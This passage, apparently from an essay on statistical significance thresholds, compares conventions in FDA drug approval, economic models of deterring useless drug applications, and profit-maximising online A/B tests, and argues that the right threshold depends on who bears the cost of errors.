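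Naimi concludes that reformers should stop looking for a universal threshold. His examples support this conclusion if "universal" means one number for all of science, but they do not count against a threshold for one type of study, such as the successful one for genome-wide significance.

### Drug approval in the United States

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a new drug works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually took this to mean two successful trials. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) cites the agency's 2019 draft guidance and describes the convention as either two controlled trials with p-values below 0.05 or one robust trial at several hospitals with a p-value below 0.005.

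A useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of looking significantly better than the comparison in one trial, and a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in both of two trials. Unlike a stricter threshold for a single trial, a second trial also guards against mistakes specific to the first.

In 1997 Congress explicitly allowed the agency to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as data on how the drug acts in the body. In February 2026 agency leaders Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that this would become the default. If each trial has 90 percent power, dropping the second raises an effective drug's chance of success from 81 to 90 percent and a useless drug's chance from 0.06 to 2.5 percent. Leaving aside the confirmatory evidence and the money saved, the change is worthwhile if *k* is below about 3.7. That could easily be true for a deadly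 disease with no treatment and false for a mild one with several.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated the significance level for different diseases that would minimise the expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. They estimated those harms from national data on the burden of each disease. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the best one-sided level was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the standard 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, stricter than the standard.

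These figures are so far apart that fairly large errors in the estimated harms would not eliminate the difference. But a regulator that accepted a 25 percent chance of approving a useless drug would probably also receive more applications for useless drugs, because companies consider the threshold when deciding what to submit.

### Thresholds that deter bad applicants

Aleksey Tetenov's *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016) models how a significance level can deter companies from seeking approval for useless drugs. Suppose a company knows that its drug is useless, a trial costs £30 million, and approval would earn £200 million. If the significance level is α, the company has a chance α of approval and expects to earn α × £200 million. When α is below 15 percent, this is less than the cost of the trial, so the company does better not to apply. In general, a significance level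 deters useless drugs if it is below the cost of the trial divided by the gain from approval. Tetenov estimated this ratio at about 15 percent for an average late-stage trial.

Hossain and colleagues extend this kind of model by letting companies choose how many patients to recruit. They define a critical level at which a company with a drug exactly as good as existing treatment would just break even. Below that level, only companies with better drugs apply, so the regulator approves no inferior ones. Lowering the level further has no benefit and discourages companies whose drugs are effective but not very profitable. The best level is therefore at or above the critical one.

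They estimate that 5 percent is about right for drugs with median revenue in the three categories they studied. For a cancer drug that would earn $5 billion, the critical level is between 10 and 20 percent. Dividing fixed cost by revenue gives similar figures. The median fixed cost of a cancer drug is $648 million, which is 13 percent of $5 billion. For heart drugs, the median fixed cost of $141 million is 4 percent of the median revenue of $3.56 billion.

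These estimates depend on which costs the company can still avoid. The fixed costs include research that the company has often paid for before the final trial, and money already spent cannot deter it from running that trial. If only $150 million of the $648 million were still unspent, the critical level for the $5 billion cancer drug would be 3 percent. The models also assume that companies know how good their drugs are, but many run trials partly to find out.

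Companies' incentives are one reason to keep the same threshold at different sample sizes. A larger trial costs more but doesn't improve a useless drug's chance of passing, so it deters bad applicants better and could even justify a looser threshold. The regulator can set this threshold without measuring harm to patients, but it has to know the companies' costs and profits. A blockbuster drug would need a stricter threshold than a drug for a rare disease.

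### Online experiments

A web company can show two versions of a page to different visitors and count how many respond. Many companies judge these experiments at the 5 percent significance level, although they know their costs and can estimate from earlier tests how much versions usually differ. In *Test & Roll* (2019), Elea McDonnell Feit and Ron Berman worked out what such a company should do to maximise profit.

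In one website example, 68 percent of visitors respond on average, the true response rates of different versions have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the company expects 100,000 visitors. A conventional test with 80 percent power to detect a relative improvement of 2 percent would need 18,468 visitors for each version. The profit-maximising test needs 2,284 for each. The company then shows everyone else the version that did better, whether or not the difference is significant.

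The next table gives the expected number of extra responses compared with picking a version without a test. Under the 5 percent rule, the company keeps its existing page unless the new one is significantly better.

| Visitors tested per version | Rule for choosing | Extra responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,284 | Better average | 1,536 |
| 2,284 | 5 percent rule | 1,278 |
| 18,468 | 5 percent rule | 1,034 |

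If the company knew from the start which version was better, it would gain 1,693. The conventional test loses more than a third of that, mostly because it shows the worse version to so many people while it runs. The significance requirement adds to the loss because it sometimes keeps an existing page that is probably worse. Manski's empirical success rule, which chooses the version with the better average and has a constant 50 percent level, suits a page that costs nothing to adopt, as it suited the free drug.

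The conventional test can also be too small. With 100 million visitors, the profit-maximising test would show each version to about 77,600 of them, four times the conventional number, because even a small mistake would affect so many people.

### What the four fields have in common

In physics, genetics and drug approval, a threshold usually applies to a whole class of claims, and individual authors do not choose it. This supports the argument that readers need a standard that authors cannot change. Genetics is also evidence against the stronger claim that a threshold is useless unless each researcher states a utility function, because the genome-wide significance threshold produced reliable findings without one. A web company running online experiments gains little from a public standard because it makes the decision itself and bears most of the consequences.

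Practice in these fields gives little support for 5 percent as a common threshold. Physicists and geneticists found it far too lenient for their searches, and the FDA's two-trial convention was much stricter than a single 5 percent test, but 5 percent is too strict for the web company.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that thresholds should always get stricter as samples grow, and none of the four fields follows it as a general rule. Lyons's example shows that physicists sometimes should, but Chen and colleagues recommend a looser threshold for large genetic studies, and the incentive models and the web company's profits can justify a constant one. Each recommendation depends on who bears the consequences of an error and how large the real effects are likely to be.

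Even the genome-wide threshold is partly based on the old convention. Geneticists counted the million tests carefully, but then divided Fisher's 0.05 by that number.
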